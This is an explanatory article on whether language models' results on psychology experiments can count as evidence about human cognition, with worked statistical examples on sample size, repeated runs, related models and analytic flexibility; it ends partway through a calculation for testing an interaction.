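# Language models' results on psychology experiments as evidence about models of human cognition

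## What does it mean to call a language model a cognitive model?

Language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from large amounts of text to assign probabilities to the next word. Cognitive psychologists study how people remember, reason, judge and choose, mostly by running experiments and looking for patterns in people's answers, including their mistakes. Since the early 2020s, researchers have been giving language models the same experiments and comparing their answers with people's. When the answers agree by some stated measure, this is called a behavioural match.

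Some of these researchers only want to describe the language model. Others take a match between its answers and people's as a reason to treat it as a cognitive model, an explicit account of how people produce their answers. Frank (2023), in *Openly accessible LLMs can help us to understand human cognition*, wrote that language models "can be construed as 'cognitive models'" and may help to explain the human mind. Researchers disagree about whether a match justifies treating a language model as a cognitive model. It depends largely on how the language model produced its answers, what the experiment compared, and what kind of agreement the researchers measured.

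### How a language model answers a question

Software splits a language model's input text, called the prompt, into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then returns a probability for every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might assign 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The software then samples a token, meaning that it picks one at random according to these probabilities, and adds it to the text. After "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77 of coming next. This process repeats until the answer is complete. One answer sampled this way is called a run.

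A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before sampling. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, "all" rises from 0.44 to about 0.58 and "that" falls from 0.08 to about 0.02. At 0, the software always picks the most probable token.

Sampling temperature affects how much a model's answers vary between runs. If a model gives 0.55 to option A and 0.45 to option B, a hundred runs will produce A every time at temperature 0 and about 55 times at temperature 1. Only the second result resembles a group of people who disagree. A researcher with access to the probabilities can also skip sampling and read off the 0.55. Hu (2026), in *AI Model Evaluation*, counts the choice between reading internal values and prompting for an answer among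 those that can lead to "drastically different conclusions" about a model's abilities.

The kind of training matters too. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may continue a request instead of answering it. When someone asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request about gravity. Jurafsky and Martin explain that developers fix this with further training, using examples of instructions with suitable responses, pairs of responses in which a person or another model preferred one, and problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics, where correct answers earn a reward. Many of these post-trained models now write out steps of reasoning before they answer. Post-training helps comparisons with people because it makes a model follow an experiment's instructions. But it also pushes the model towards correct answers, which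 is a problem because many classic experiments are interesting precisely because most people get them wrong.

### What an experiment consists of

The framing effect, for example, is a change in people's choices when the same gamble is described as a possible loss instead of a possible gain. Each gamble is an item, the two wordings are the conditions, and the people who choose are the participants. If 30% of participants take the risky option under the gain wording and 60% under the loss wording, the effect is 30 percentage points. Psychologists care about the effect as indirect evidence of a construct, Hu's term for something they cannot observe, such as an ability or a habit of thought.

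To move an experiment from people to a language model, researchers go through three steps, which Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models*, set out:

1. Adapt the materials. Raven's Progressive Matrices, for example, is a visual reasoning test, and Webb and colleagues turned its pictures into digits.
2. Choose a linking hypothesis, a rule that turns the model's output into something comparable with human data. For a choice between A and B this is easy. For reading times it is not, and researchers commonly let the improbability of a word stand in for the time people take to read it.
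3. Compute how well the two sets of numbers fit.

An apparent match, or mismatch, can come from any of these steps.

It is also unclear what corresponds to a participant in a language model experiment. Human participants have different histories, but repeated runs of a model all come from one network. Ong (2024), in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, contrasts the view that each output resembles a draw from the distribution of individual human answers with the view that it is closer to a population average, an aggregate summary of human knowledge. Researchers who treat an average as an individual may draw biased conclusions.

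### What a cognitive model is

Cognitive models were around long before language models, and most of them are tiny. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, describe such models as "algorithmic hypotheses" about how behaviour comes about. Their running example is a person choosing repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payout rates. One hypothesis about how the person learns is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, from 1972:

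V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the payout the person expects from a machine, r is the reward they receive, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the reward and the expected payout. Suppose V starts at 0 and α is 0.3. If the person pulls the left machine and wins 1, V becomes 0 + 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.3. If they pull it again and win nothing, V falls to 0.3 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.3) = 0.21.

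A second formula turns expected values into choice probabilities. The probability of choosing left is exp(βV_left) / [exp(βV_left) + exp(βV_right)], where β sets how consistently the person chooses the machine with the higher expected value. With β at 5 and the value of the untried right machine still at 0, the model gives a 74% chance that the person pulls left again. Under a rival hypothesis, people repeat a choice after a win and switch after a loss, except for 5% of the time, when they choose at random. The chance of another left pull is then 2.5%. The third pull is therefore evidence about which process the person uses, though a single pull is weak evidence.

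The Rescorla–Wagner account has only two adjustable parameters, each with a meaning. GPT-3, the OpenAI model in the best-known early study of this kind, has 175 billion, and nobody chose any of them to express a hypothesis about people. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) gives the usual reasons for building models, which are that they make theories concrete, remove ambiguities and yield testable predictions. A language model yields predictions, but whether it makes a theory concrete is much less obvious. The paper's own programme includes a further stage, in which scientists derive "a reductive understanding" of how a successful model solves its task.

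In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which a system can be described. The computational level specifies what the system computes and why; for the slot machines, this is how to earn the most from options of unknown value. The algorithmic level specifies the representations and steps it uses, such as the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The implementational level is the physical machinery, whether neurons or chips. Two systems can compute the same thing by different steps, as a pocket calculator and a child with pencil and paper do when they add. Ong finds no consensus on how to compare language models with people, or at which of these levels.

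### Three uses of a language model's results

Ong illustrates the next difficulty with a cartoon experiment in which a language model is given a choice and picks a star. In the paradigm Ong calls GPT-ology, a researcher concludes that GPT can "star-ify". In the second, language models as computational models, a researcher concludes that statistical learning is sufficient for star-ifying. In the third, silicon sampling, a researcher uses the model in place of human participants and concludes that people may star-ify under similar conditions. Dividing the research slightly differently helps in judging what the results imply about human cognition.

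In the most ambitious use, the language model is the candidate model of the mind. A match between its results and people's then counts in its favour, much as a good fit to the slot-machine data counts in favour of the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Shah and Varma defend a modest version, arguing that if a model's pattern of performance matches people's, researchers are justified in using it to predict human behaviour. They also argue that prediction matters more than explanation. Prediction is enough for silicon sampling. But a model may predict behaviour reliably without showing how people do the task, so anyone who wants to explain the process needs a further argument.

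Researchers can also use a language model to test someone else's theory. If a theory holds that learners need some inborn knowledge to acquire a skill, and a network without that knowledge acquires the skill from text, the result counts against the theory, whether or not the network resembles a person in other ways. Ong calls this an existence proof and points out that it is asymmetric. A model's success shows that certain conditions are sufficient for a capability, but its failure doesn't show that whatever it lacks is necessary, since a newer model with the same lack may succeed.

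In the remaining use, a researcher fits a standard cognitive model, such as the Rescorla–Wagner rule, to the language model's own choices to estimate, say, its learning rate. The fitted model describes the language model compactly, but on its own it is not evidence about people. Fitting the same cognitive model to human choices would allow a comparison, and any evidence about people would then depend on the quality of that comparison.

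### Four measures of match

"The model behaves like people" can mean several things. The invented figures below show the percentage of correct answers on four items, two worded concretely and two abstractly.

| Item | Wording | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | concrete | 90 | 30 | 70 | 75 |
| 2 | concrete | 70 | 50 | 90 | 65 |
| 3 | abstract | 50 | 70 | 30 | 55 |
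| 4 | abstract | 30 | 90 | 50 | 45 |
| Average | | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Effect of wording | | 40 | −40 | 40 | 20 |

The weakest measure is whether a model has the same overall accuracy as people. All three models pass it, even Model A, for which the items people find easy are hard. A stronger measure is whether the model shows the same effect as people, which rules out Model A but not Model B. Whether the model orders items from easy to hard as people do is, in most cases, a stronger measure still. Model B fails it because it reverses the order within each condition. Model C orders all four items as people do, but its effect is half the size of theirs. The ranking of measures is therefore not strict, and a careful study will report more than one.

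The most demanding of the four measures is the probability a model gives to each choice that each person made. Researchers usually report it as the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, summed or averaged over choices. Lower scores are better, and confident errors raise the score sharply. If the person at the slot machines does pull left a third time, the Rescorla–Wagner account scores −ln(0.74) = 0.30, the switch-after-a-loss account scores −ln(0.025) = 3.69, and a coin toss would score 0.69. Even a perfect model does not reach zero, because people differ. On item 1, where 90% of people answer correctly, a model that gives exactly 0.9 to the correct answer averages 0.33, and Model C, which gives it 0.75, averages 0.40. The best score that any model could reach is called the noise ceiling. NLL is the main measure in the dispute over Centaur,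 a language model trained on human choices.

### GPT-3 as a participant

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2023), the study that made the method popular, used several of these measures, and its results differ between them. The study began with twelve short scenarios from famous experiments. With the temperature at 0, GPT-3 answered six correctly, and Binz and Schulz classed all twelve answers as human-like.

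The apparently perfect match depended on generous scoring, which counted an answer as human-like if it was either correct or a common human mistake. In the cab problem, people typically neglect how common each colour of taxi is. GPT-3 did not, and its answer still counted as human-like. In Wason's card selection task, it chose the two logically correct cards, while most people choose a different pair. Requiring only that a person could have given the answer is a weaker standard than any of the four measures above.

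Binz and Schulz were themselves wary of these results because GPT-3's training data probably included the scenarios or similar ones, and because small changes to the scenarios led to wrong answers. GPT-3 chose an incorrect pair when they listed Wason's cards in a different order. When they told it that 15% of a city's cabs were blue and the other 85% were green, it gave a 20% probability that the cab in an accident was black.

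They therefore turned to tasks newly generated by a program. On more than 13,000 choices between gambles, the largest version of GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than people. It showed three of six well-known human biases, including the framing effect. Generating new problems is a good defence against memorised answers, but perhaps less so for the biases, because that test repeated an analysis by Kahneman and Tversky that is among the most discussed in psychology.

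The most instructive result came from a slot-machine task in which the player has either one free choice left or six. In the short games GPT-3 lost about as much as people did by choosing the worse machine, and over the whole experiment it lost less. But the experiment was designed to detect a particular strategy. People deliberately try the less familiar machine more often when many choices remain, because they can use what they learn in later choices. A regression fitted to GPT-3's choices showed no sign of this.

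Binz and Schulz's conclusions were mainly about GPT-3, which they thought could pass as a valid subject in some of the experiments. Current models are far more capable, so GPT-3's particular failures are mostly of historical interest, but the method is still relevant.

### Models that take the same stimuli as people

A language model is much harder to understand than a two-parameter rule such as Rescorla–Wagner, but Frank and Goodman (2026), in *Cognitive modeling using artificial intelligence*, give a reason to use one. They describe the current generation of AI models as "stimulus computable", meaning that the models can work on stimuli similar to those that people experience. The Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot read an experiment's instructions, so a researcher has to decide in advance what the options are and what counts as a reward, and supply both as numbers. The researcher therefore does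 some of the interpretation that a participant would do. Because a language model takes the wording itself as input, it can in principle make predictions about the effects of wording, background knowledge or an unfamiliar cover story, which the rule alone cannot do.

Frank and Goodman say the use they find most exciting requires training on human-scale data and evaluation with careful experimental probes. Most of the language models in this literature do not meet the first condition. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, orders of magnitude more text than any child encounters. Ong cites a smaller-scale 2024 study by Vong and colleagues, who trained a network on video and sound from a camera worn by a single infant and found evidence that it had learned to connect words with what they refer to. A network like that is a far more plausible stand-in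 for a human learner than a commercial chatbot, but researchers can use it in far fewer experiments.

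## How much data does it take to show that a model answers differently in two conditions?

Researchers often infer from a few dozen answers that a language model shows the same effect as people, but the match is only worth explaining if the model really has the effect. Suppose a researcher gives a model 20 reasoning problems in concrete wording and 20 different problems in abstract wording, and runs each problem once. The model gets 14 of the concrete problems right (70%) and 9 of the abstract ones (45%), an apparent effect of 25 percentage points.

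The researcher wants to learn about all the problems of this kind that could have been written, not just these 40. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen set. The model's true accuracy in a condition is its accuracy over that whole set, and another draw of 20 problems would have given a somewhat different score. The 25-point difference could therefore come from the wording or from which problems happened to be drawn.

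### 14 out of 20 against 9 out of 20

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. For a proportion from a small sample, a good choice is the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. With n items, an observed proportion p and z = 1.96, its two ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 14 of 20 this gives 48% to 85%, and for 9 of 20 it gives 26% to 66%. So the data are consistent with a model that solves anywhere from about half to about 85% of all concrete problems.

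Two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is clear, so Fisher's exact test, which tests the difference directly, is a better check. The model gave 23 correct answers out of 40, 14 in one condition and 9 in the other. If wording made no difference, those 23 would be divided between the conditions at random, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 20% of the time (p = 0.20). That is well above 0.05, the level below which psychologists conventionally call a result statistically significant.

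Wording may still have an effect. An extension of Wilson's method to differences gives an interval for the effect of −5 to +50 percentage points. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely gives a 94% probability that the model's true accuracy is higher with concrete wording. These 40 answers are some evidence of an effect, but they are far too few to estimate its size with any precision.

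### Why the usual interval fails

Most software offers a simpler interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between an observed proportion and the true one. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

For 14 of 20, the simple formula gives an interval of 50% to 90%, which is close to Wilson's. But for 19 of 20 it gives 85% to 105%, and for 20 of 20 the standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. That is too narrow, because a model with a true accuracy of 90% has a 12% chance of getting 20 out of 20. The Wilson interval for a perfect score is much more sensible, running from 84% to 100%.

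The simple formula goes wrong because it calculates the standard error from the observed proportion. The Wilson interval instead contains every possible true accuracy that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that true accuracy. If the true accuracy were 48%, the standard error would be 11 points, and the observed 70% would be 1.96 standard errors above it. If it were 85%, the standard error would be only 8 points, and 70% would be 1.96 standard errors below it. The interval therefore runs from 48% to 85%, and it extends further below 70% than above it because the standard error is larger at the lower end.

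In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulated data to measure how often different types of interval contain the true accuracy, a figure known as coverage. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, and for each one generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which researchers build by resampling their own data, also fell short of the 95% target. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones stayed close to it even in the smallest data sets.

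If every true accuracy is equally likely, then every score from 0 to n on n questions is equally likely too. With 3 questions, half of all data sets are therefore entirely right or entirely wrong. For these, the normal interval has no width and misses the true accuracy, so a nominal 95% interval can cover the true accuracy at most 50% of the time. The maximum is 82% with 10 questions and 90% with 20.

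These failures also occur in real data. On a public 20-question test of tool use, Bowyer and colleagues found that some models' normal-approximation intervals extended past 100% or had zero width.

Miller recommends the normal formula and considers bootstrapping unnecessary in most cases, but has in mind tests with large numbers of questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the formula works well with thousands. Psychological experiments on language models usually have far fewer items, so there is a strong case for Wilson or Bayesian intervals. These take one line of code and work as well as the normal formula in large samples.

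### How many items are enough?

Power is the probability that an experiment yields a significant result when an effect of a given size exists. Researchers conventionally aim for 80%. If the true accuracies really are 70% and 45%, the number of items needed in each condition is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.25² ≈ 58

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power target. Slightly different approximations give 60 or 61, and the more conservative exact test requires about 68, so 60 per condition is a reasonable round figure. The experiment with 20 per condition had little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference.

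Low power leads to exaggerated effects as well as missed ones. If the model gets 14 of 20 right with concrete wording, the exact test reaches significance only when the abstract score drops to 6 or lower, a gap of at least 40 percentage points. If the true difference is 25 points, a significant result here will overstate it by at least 15. If journals and researchers prefer significant results, the published record will contain many exaggerated effects.

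Halving the difference between two conditions roughly quadruples the number of items needed to detect it. Telling a rate of 70% from 60% takes about 350 items per condition, and telling 70% from 65% takes nearly 1,400. Showing that a model's effect differs from people's takes even more data, because it requires comparing two differences.

### Using the same items in both conditions

So far the two conditions have contained different problems, so some of the variation in the scores comes from the abstract condition getting harder or easier problems by chance. The researcher can remove this variation by writing every problem in both wordings and comparing the scores on the two versions of each problem.

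This is often awkward with human participants, who remember the first version when they see the second. A language model that gets each prompt in a new conversation has no such memory, so pairing costs almost nothing. Suppose the same 20 problems, tested in both wordings, again give 14 and 9 correct answers, distributed like this:

| | Abstract version right | Abstract version wrong |
|---|---|---|
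| Concrete version right | 8 | 6 |
| Concrete version wrong | 1 | 5 |

McNemar's test uses only the problems on which the outcome changed. Here there are 7, and 6 of them changed in favour of the concrete wording. If wording made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as lopsided as 6 to 1 in either direction would occur 12.5% of the time. That is lower than the 20% from the unpaired test, but still not significant at the 5% level. With 14 and 9 correct answers on 20 shared problems, no pattern of changes could be significant, because even the most favourable, 5 to 0, gives a p-value of 0.0625.

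Pairing helps more in planning a study. The formula for the number of items then uses the variance of the difference between two versions of the same item instead of the sum of their separate variances. With the proportions in the table, the researcher needs 37 problems, each in both wordings, instead of about 60 for each condition. Pairing reduces the number of problems needed by more when problems that are hard in one wording also tend to be hard in the other, and here that correlation is 0.37.

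*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) estimates the gain from pairing on data from public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on a shared set of questions. It compares pairs of models instead of pairs of conditions, but the mathematics is the same. Across 40 pairs of scores, the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

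Even with pairing, 11 of the 40 comparisons involved gaps too small for the test to detect with 80% power. On a different test, with 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were also too small to detect with that power. If thousands of questions are often too few to detect the gaps between leading models, an effect of a few points in a psychology experiment with 20 items deserves little weight.

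Kotawala also warns that researchers who have only a calculator for unpaired designs may take its output for one condition and multiply it by 1 minus the correlation. With three of the five calculators and formulas that Kotawala tried, this shortcut gives about half the correct number. For example, when 65% is compared with 60% at a correlation of 0.3, it gives 515 items instead of 1,028. For the wording experiment, it would give 19 problems instead of 37, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that 20 were enough.

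### A thousand answers to 20 problems

Writing 40 good new problems may take days, while running the existing ones 50 times takes a few minutes. So suppose the researcher goes back to the original design, with different problems in each condition, and runs every problem 50 times, which gives 1,000 answers per condition. The scores again come out at 70% and 45%. If these were 1,000 independent observations, the 25-point gap would be almost 12 standard errors, and the p-value would have about 30 zeros after the decimal point.

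Fifty answers to one problem are not independent, and they mostly show how the model answers that problem. If the problem is about something the model knows well, all 50 answers benefit. Treating repeated measurements of one thing as measurements of many things is called pseudoreplication, and statisticians in other fields have warned about it for decades.

The design effect measures how much information the repetition wastes. For m answers per item it is

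1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance in the answers that comes from differences between items. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.6 = 30.4, and 1,000 answers are worth about 33 independent ones. The table shows how little the later runs add.

| Runs per problem | Answers per condition | Effective sample size |
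|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 100 | 29 |
| 10 | 200 | 31 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 33 |

The effective sample size can't exceed the number of items divided by ρ, which here is 20/0.6, or about 33. With an effective sample of 33 in each condition, the gap is about 2.1 standard errors and p is around 0.04. The extra runs helped somewhat by averaging out the randomness of individual answers, but the result is borderline and much less certain than the raw count suggests.

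How much repetition helps depends on ρ. Miller works through a case in which the difficulty of questions is spread evenly, from those the model never gets right to those it always does, which gives a ρ of one third. Two runs per question then cut the variance of the score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. A researcher can analyse the data correctly without knowing ρ by averaging the runs for each problem and treating the 20 averages as the data.

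If the answer is a single token and the model's probabilities are available, Miller recommends using the probabilities directly, which removes the randomness of sampling. Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute. At temperature 0, ρ is essentially 1, and 1,000 answers provide only as much information as 20 independent ones. Temperature 0 also rounds the model's chance of getting a true-or-false question right to 0% or 100%. In one of Miller's examples, this rounding triples the variance between questions, and in another it moves the expected score from 67% to 75%.

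### Ten runs of 12 problems

In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models 12 problems from classic research on human reasoning, including Wason's card selection task and the Monty Hall problem. They prompted each model with each problem ten times. GPT-4 did best, with a correct answer and correct reasoning in 69.2% of cases. Claude 2 came second with 55.0%.

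GPT-4's 69.2% is 83 of 120 answers. If the answers were independent, the Wilson interval would be 60% to 77%. If ρ were again 0.6, the 120 answers would carry as much information as about 19 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 47% to 85%. The p-value for GPT-4's lead over Claude 2 would be about 0.02 with independent answers and 0.37 with ρ at 0.6, although a paired analysis could recover some of the lost precision. Only eight of the 12 problems are distinct tasks, because three are easier versions of others in the set and two are versions of a single question about the order of births in a family.

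Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi stress that a model often gives both right and wrong answers to the same prompt, and repeated runs are the right evidence for that. They also compared the classic versions of three tasks with easier versions, on which people do better, and found that models mostly didn't show the same improvement. Each comparison used only one text per version. Ten runs can show that a model handles those two texts differently, but not how it handles classic and easier versions in general, because the two texts differ in many details besides the one that makes the problem easier for people.

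### Items from the same template

Items can also be related without being identical. Binz and Schulz used a program to generate new tasks, to guard against memorised answers, and many later researchers have similarly put new names and numbers into a fixed template. A program can turn ten templates into any number of items. But a model that does badly on one variant of a template will probably do badly on most of the others, so the items aren't independent.

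In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a collection of school mathematics problems made from templates, and recorded how much a small language model's score varied between sets. When the 100 problems came from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, it was 9.2 points. Differences between templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance. Ordinary 95% intervals were about as wide with ten templates as with 100, so the proportion that contained the true score fell from 99% with 100 templates to 51% with ten.

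When ρ between variants of one template is 0.74, 20 problems made from four templates give about as much information as five independent problems. Some groupings matter much less. In a test built from real programming tasks, Qiu found a median ρ of only 0.034 between tasks from the same software project. Because ρ varies this much, it has to be estimated for each grouping.

A pilot study can provide such an estimate. Using 15 other questions, Qiu predicted that moving from 100 templates to ten would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49, and the actual factor on new questions was 3.52. This prediction required a version of the formula that accounted for how few templates there were to draw from. The textbook design effect gave 2.77. The textbook formula is therefore good enough to show that a design has a problem, but it can be off by about a fifth when the pool of templates is small.

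Once the data are collected, the usual remedy is to compute clustered standard errors, which allow answers within a group to be correlated and treat only the groups as independent. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. The method works poorly with few groups, and no analysis can fully make up for having only a handful of templates. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered normal intervals missed their target coverage in small samples, and only a Bayesian model of the groups came close. Qiu resampled whole templates and found that, with ten of them, the intervals covered the true value 85% of the time instead of 95%.

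### What different kinds of repetition can show

*The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, a 1973 paper by the psycholinguist Herbert Clark, criticized how researchers in his field analyzed their experiments. They would, for example, compare how fast people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and calculate p-values from the variation between participants only. A significant result showed that new participants would probably also read these nouns faster than these verbs, but the researchers drew conclusions about nouns and verbs in general. Clark argued that the words are also a sample, so the analysis has to account for variation between words as well as between participants. He proposed combining a test across participants, F₁, with a test across items (here, words), F₂, into a single conservative statistic, F₁F₂/(F₁ + F₂). Psychologists now mostly use regression models with separate terms for participants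 and items.

The fallacy is easier to commit with language models, because a thousand runs can look like a sample of participants in a spreadsheet when there may be no such sample. The conclusions a researcher can draw depend on what the experiment varied.

| What the researcher samples | What the result can generalise to |
|---|---|
| Runs | Further answers from this model to the same prompts, at the same settings |
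| Items | Other items of the same kind |
| Wordings | Other ways of putting the same items |
| Models | Other models from the population that the researcher sampled |

Each row needs its own repetition, and a large number in one row doesn't make up for a 1 in another. If the researcher in the running example used the same instruction before every problem, the result has been shown only for that instruction, no matter how many problems were tested. Testing a fair sample of wordings would support a more general claim, but what the problems measure would remain a separate question of validity.

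Not every study needs all four. Someone who wants to know whether GPT-4 solves the Monty Hall problem as usually written needs only repeated runs of that problem. A conclusion about reasoning, or about language models in general, needs more than data from one text and one model.

In *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank turned to developmental psychology for ways to test what models can do. In a thread from April 2023, Frank called many tests of models' cognitive abilities "deeply flawed" and set out some ground rules from experimental psychology. Chat models often come without fixed version numbers or random seeds, so other researchers can't reproduce their answers exactly. Frank suggested treating them as "non-human subjects". This is useful because few psychologists would accept a claim about a child's grasp of causality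 from one question asked once, and a claim about a chatbot also needs more evidence than that.

### Models from one family

Testing more models may not solve the problem of having only one subject, because the models can be related. Developers often produce many versions from one base model, with different post-training or longer context windows. These versions share most of their training data and often most of their parameters, so counting them as independent subjects overstates the evidence that a result holds for language models in general.

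*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) gave 35 models seven experiments on learning and decision-making. Of these models, 24 are versions of Meta's Llama 2 or derived from it, so their results may not be independent. If the correlation between results within that family were 0.5, the 24 models would provide about as much evidence as two independent ones.

Coda-Forno and colleagues used multilevel regression, which in its simplest form gives each group of related models its own baseline and estimates how far a feature, such as post-training on human feedback, shifts a model from that baseline. Comparing a base model with its own chat version holds most other things constant, much as pairing items does. With this method, they found that post-training on human feedback raised metacognition, measured by how well a model's stated confidence tracked the quality of its choices.

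Models from the same family can behave differently. In a game where players inflate a balloon for money and lose everything if it bursts, Llama 2 70B and its chat version earned the same score but had opposite attitudes to risk. Keeping only one model per family therefore throws away informative comparisons, although treating all 35 models as independent overstates the evidence.

Multilevel analysis is limited when a feature hardly varies within model families. Coda-Forno and colleagues also found that open models took fewer risks than proprietary ones, with a p-value below 0.001. But their six proprietary models came from three companies, and 24 of their 29 open models belonged to the Llama 2 family. No family contained both open and proprietary models, so the regression could not compare the two within a family. The finding reasonably describes those 35 models, but despite the low p-value,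 there are very few independent cases to support a claim about open models in general.

### Choosing among prompts and settings

These calculations also assume that the researcher chose one analysis in advance, but trying another prompt, temperature or model takes only minutes. If there is no effect and each attempt has a 5% chance of a false positive, ten independent attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Attempts that reuse the same items are not independent, so the chance will usually be lower than 40%, but still well above 5%.

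*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) examined how much such choices matter. Cummins had language models simulate 85 real people who had completed two questionnaires, one on the belief that people get what they deserve and one on gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Combining nine models, several temperatures or levels of reasoning effort, three amounts of demographic detail and three ways of presenting the questions gave 252 configurations, all of which a researcher could defend.

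The two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.26 among the real people and between −0.40 and 0.78 among the simulated people, depending on the configuration. The most accurate configuration, GPT-3.5 at temperature 1, gave 0.24. With its other settings unchanged, it gave 0.17 at temperature 0, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. These correlations follow no pattern that a researcher could have used to choose a temperature.

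Random variation between runs can't explain the whole spread, because the configurations at temperature 0 covered the same range. Sampling error in the human data is a more serious objection, because with 85 people the 95% interval for the human correlation runs from 0.05 to 0.45. Cummins checked this by repeatedly splitting the people into two halves and using one half to predict the correlation in the other. The typical error was 0.24, compared with 0.26 for a simulated sample. By that standard, the models predicted the human correlation almost as well as a small group of real people did.

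The same check shows that a researcher who looks for a configuration that works will nearly always find one. In 99.7% of the splits, at least one configuration predicted the correlation better than the other half of the people did, although on average only 45% of configurations did. The configuration that did so most often had no demographic information about the people it was supposed to simulate, which suggests that its success had little to do with simulating them. Configurations that ranked people more accurately on the first questionnaire tended to be slightly worse at recovering the correlation between the two questionnaires.

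Cummins then revisited a well-known study by Argyle and colleagues, who had reported that GPT-3 could reproduce patterns in survey data. Across 66 alternative configurations, the correlation between human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Both figures come from defensible choices, yet a reader could take the lower one as a failure and the higher one as a success.

To deal with this honestly, a researcher can choose the prompt and settings on one set of items and then run the experiment once on another set. Or they can run every reasonable combination of prompt and settings and report the full range of results. The second approach is more informative when there is no good reason to prefer one combination, which is usually the case at present.

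### What a study should report

Miller suggests that every score should come with its standard error, the number of questions and, where questions are related, the number of groups. For a comparison between two conditions of a psychology experiment, the minimum is somewhat longer:

- The exact model version, the dates of testing, the full prompts, the temperature and other settings, and whether each item started a new conversation.
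- Separate counts of items, templates, wordings, runs and models. "1,000 responses" is not an adequate description of 20 problems with 50 runs each.
- The effect with an interval suited to the sample size. In the running example that means 25 points, with an interval from −5 to +50, as well as the two percentages.
- The smallest effect that the researcher wanted to detect, and the power to detect it with the planned number of items.
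- How the analysis dealt with repeated runs, shared templates and related models, with an estimate of ρ where the data allow one.
- Every prompt and configuration that the researcher tried, including those they abandoned, and whether they chose the final one before or after seeing results.
- The answers to each item in each run, so that other researchers can pair the items or group them differently.

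## When do a model and people show the same effect?

Suppose people solve 80% of problems in concrete wording and 60% in abstract wording, while a language model solves 95% and 85%. Each percentage comes from 100 independent answers. The effect of wording is 20 percentage points for people (p = 0.002) and 10 points for the model (p = 0.02). Both effects are significant and favour concrete wording, so a researcher might report that the model shows the human effect, even though the model's effect is half the size. Neither p-value tests whether the two effects differ, because each compares one effect with zero.

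### Comparing p-values

Finding a significant effect in people but not in a model doesn't show that the two differ. Gelman and Stern (2006) warned against this inference in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" Is Not Itself Statistically Significant*. On a blog, Andrew Gelman illustrated the point with two experiments that estimate effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first result is clearly significant and the second clearly isn't, but the difference of 15 has a standard error of √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14, so it could easily be chance. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman points out that even results with p = 0.005 and p = 0.2, from two otherwise identical experiments, are only about 1.1 standard errors apart.

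Comparing significance levels instead of testing the difference is a common mistake in good journals. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers, 2011) reviewed 513 articles and found 157 in which the mistake was possible. Of these, 78 tested the difference properly and 79 compared significance levels at least once. For about a third of the 79, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues were convinced that the proper test would have been significant anyway.

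### Testing the interaction

The proper test is of the interaction, which here is people's effect minus the model's, or 10 points. All four scores contribute to its standard error:

√[(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 100] ≈ 0.076

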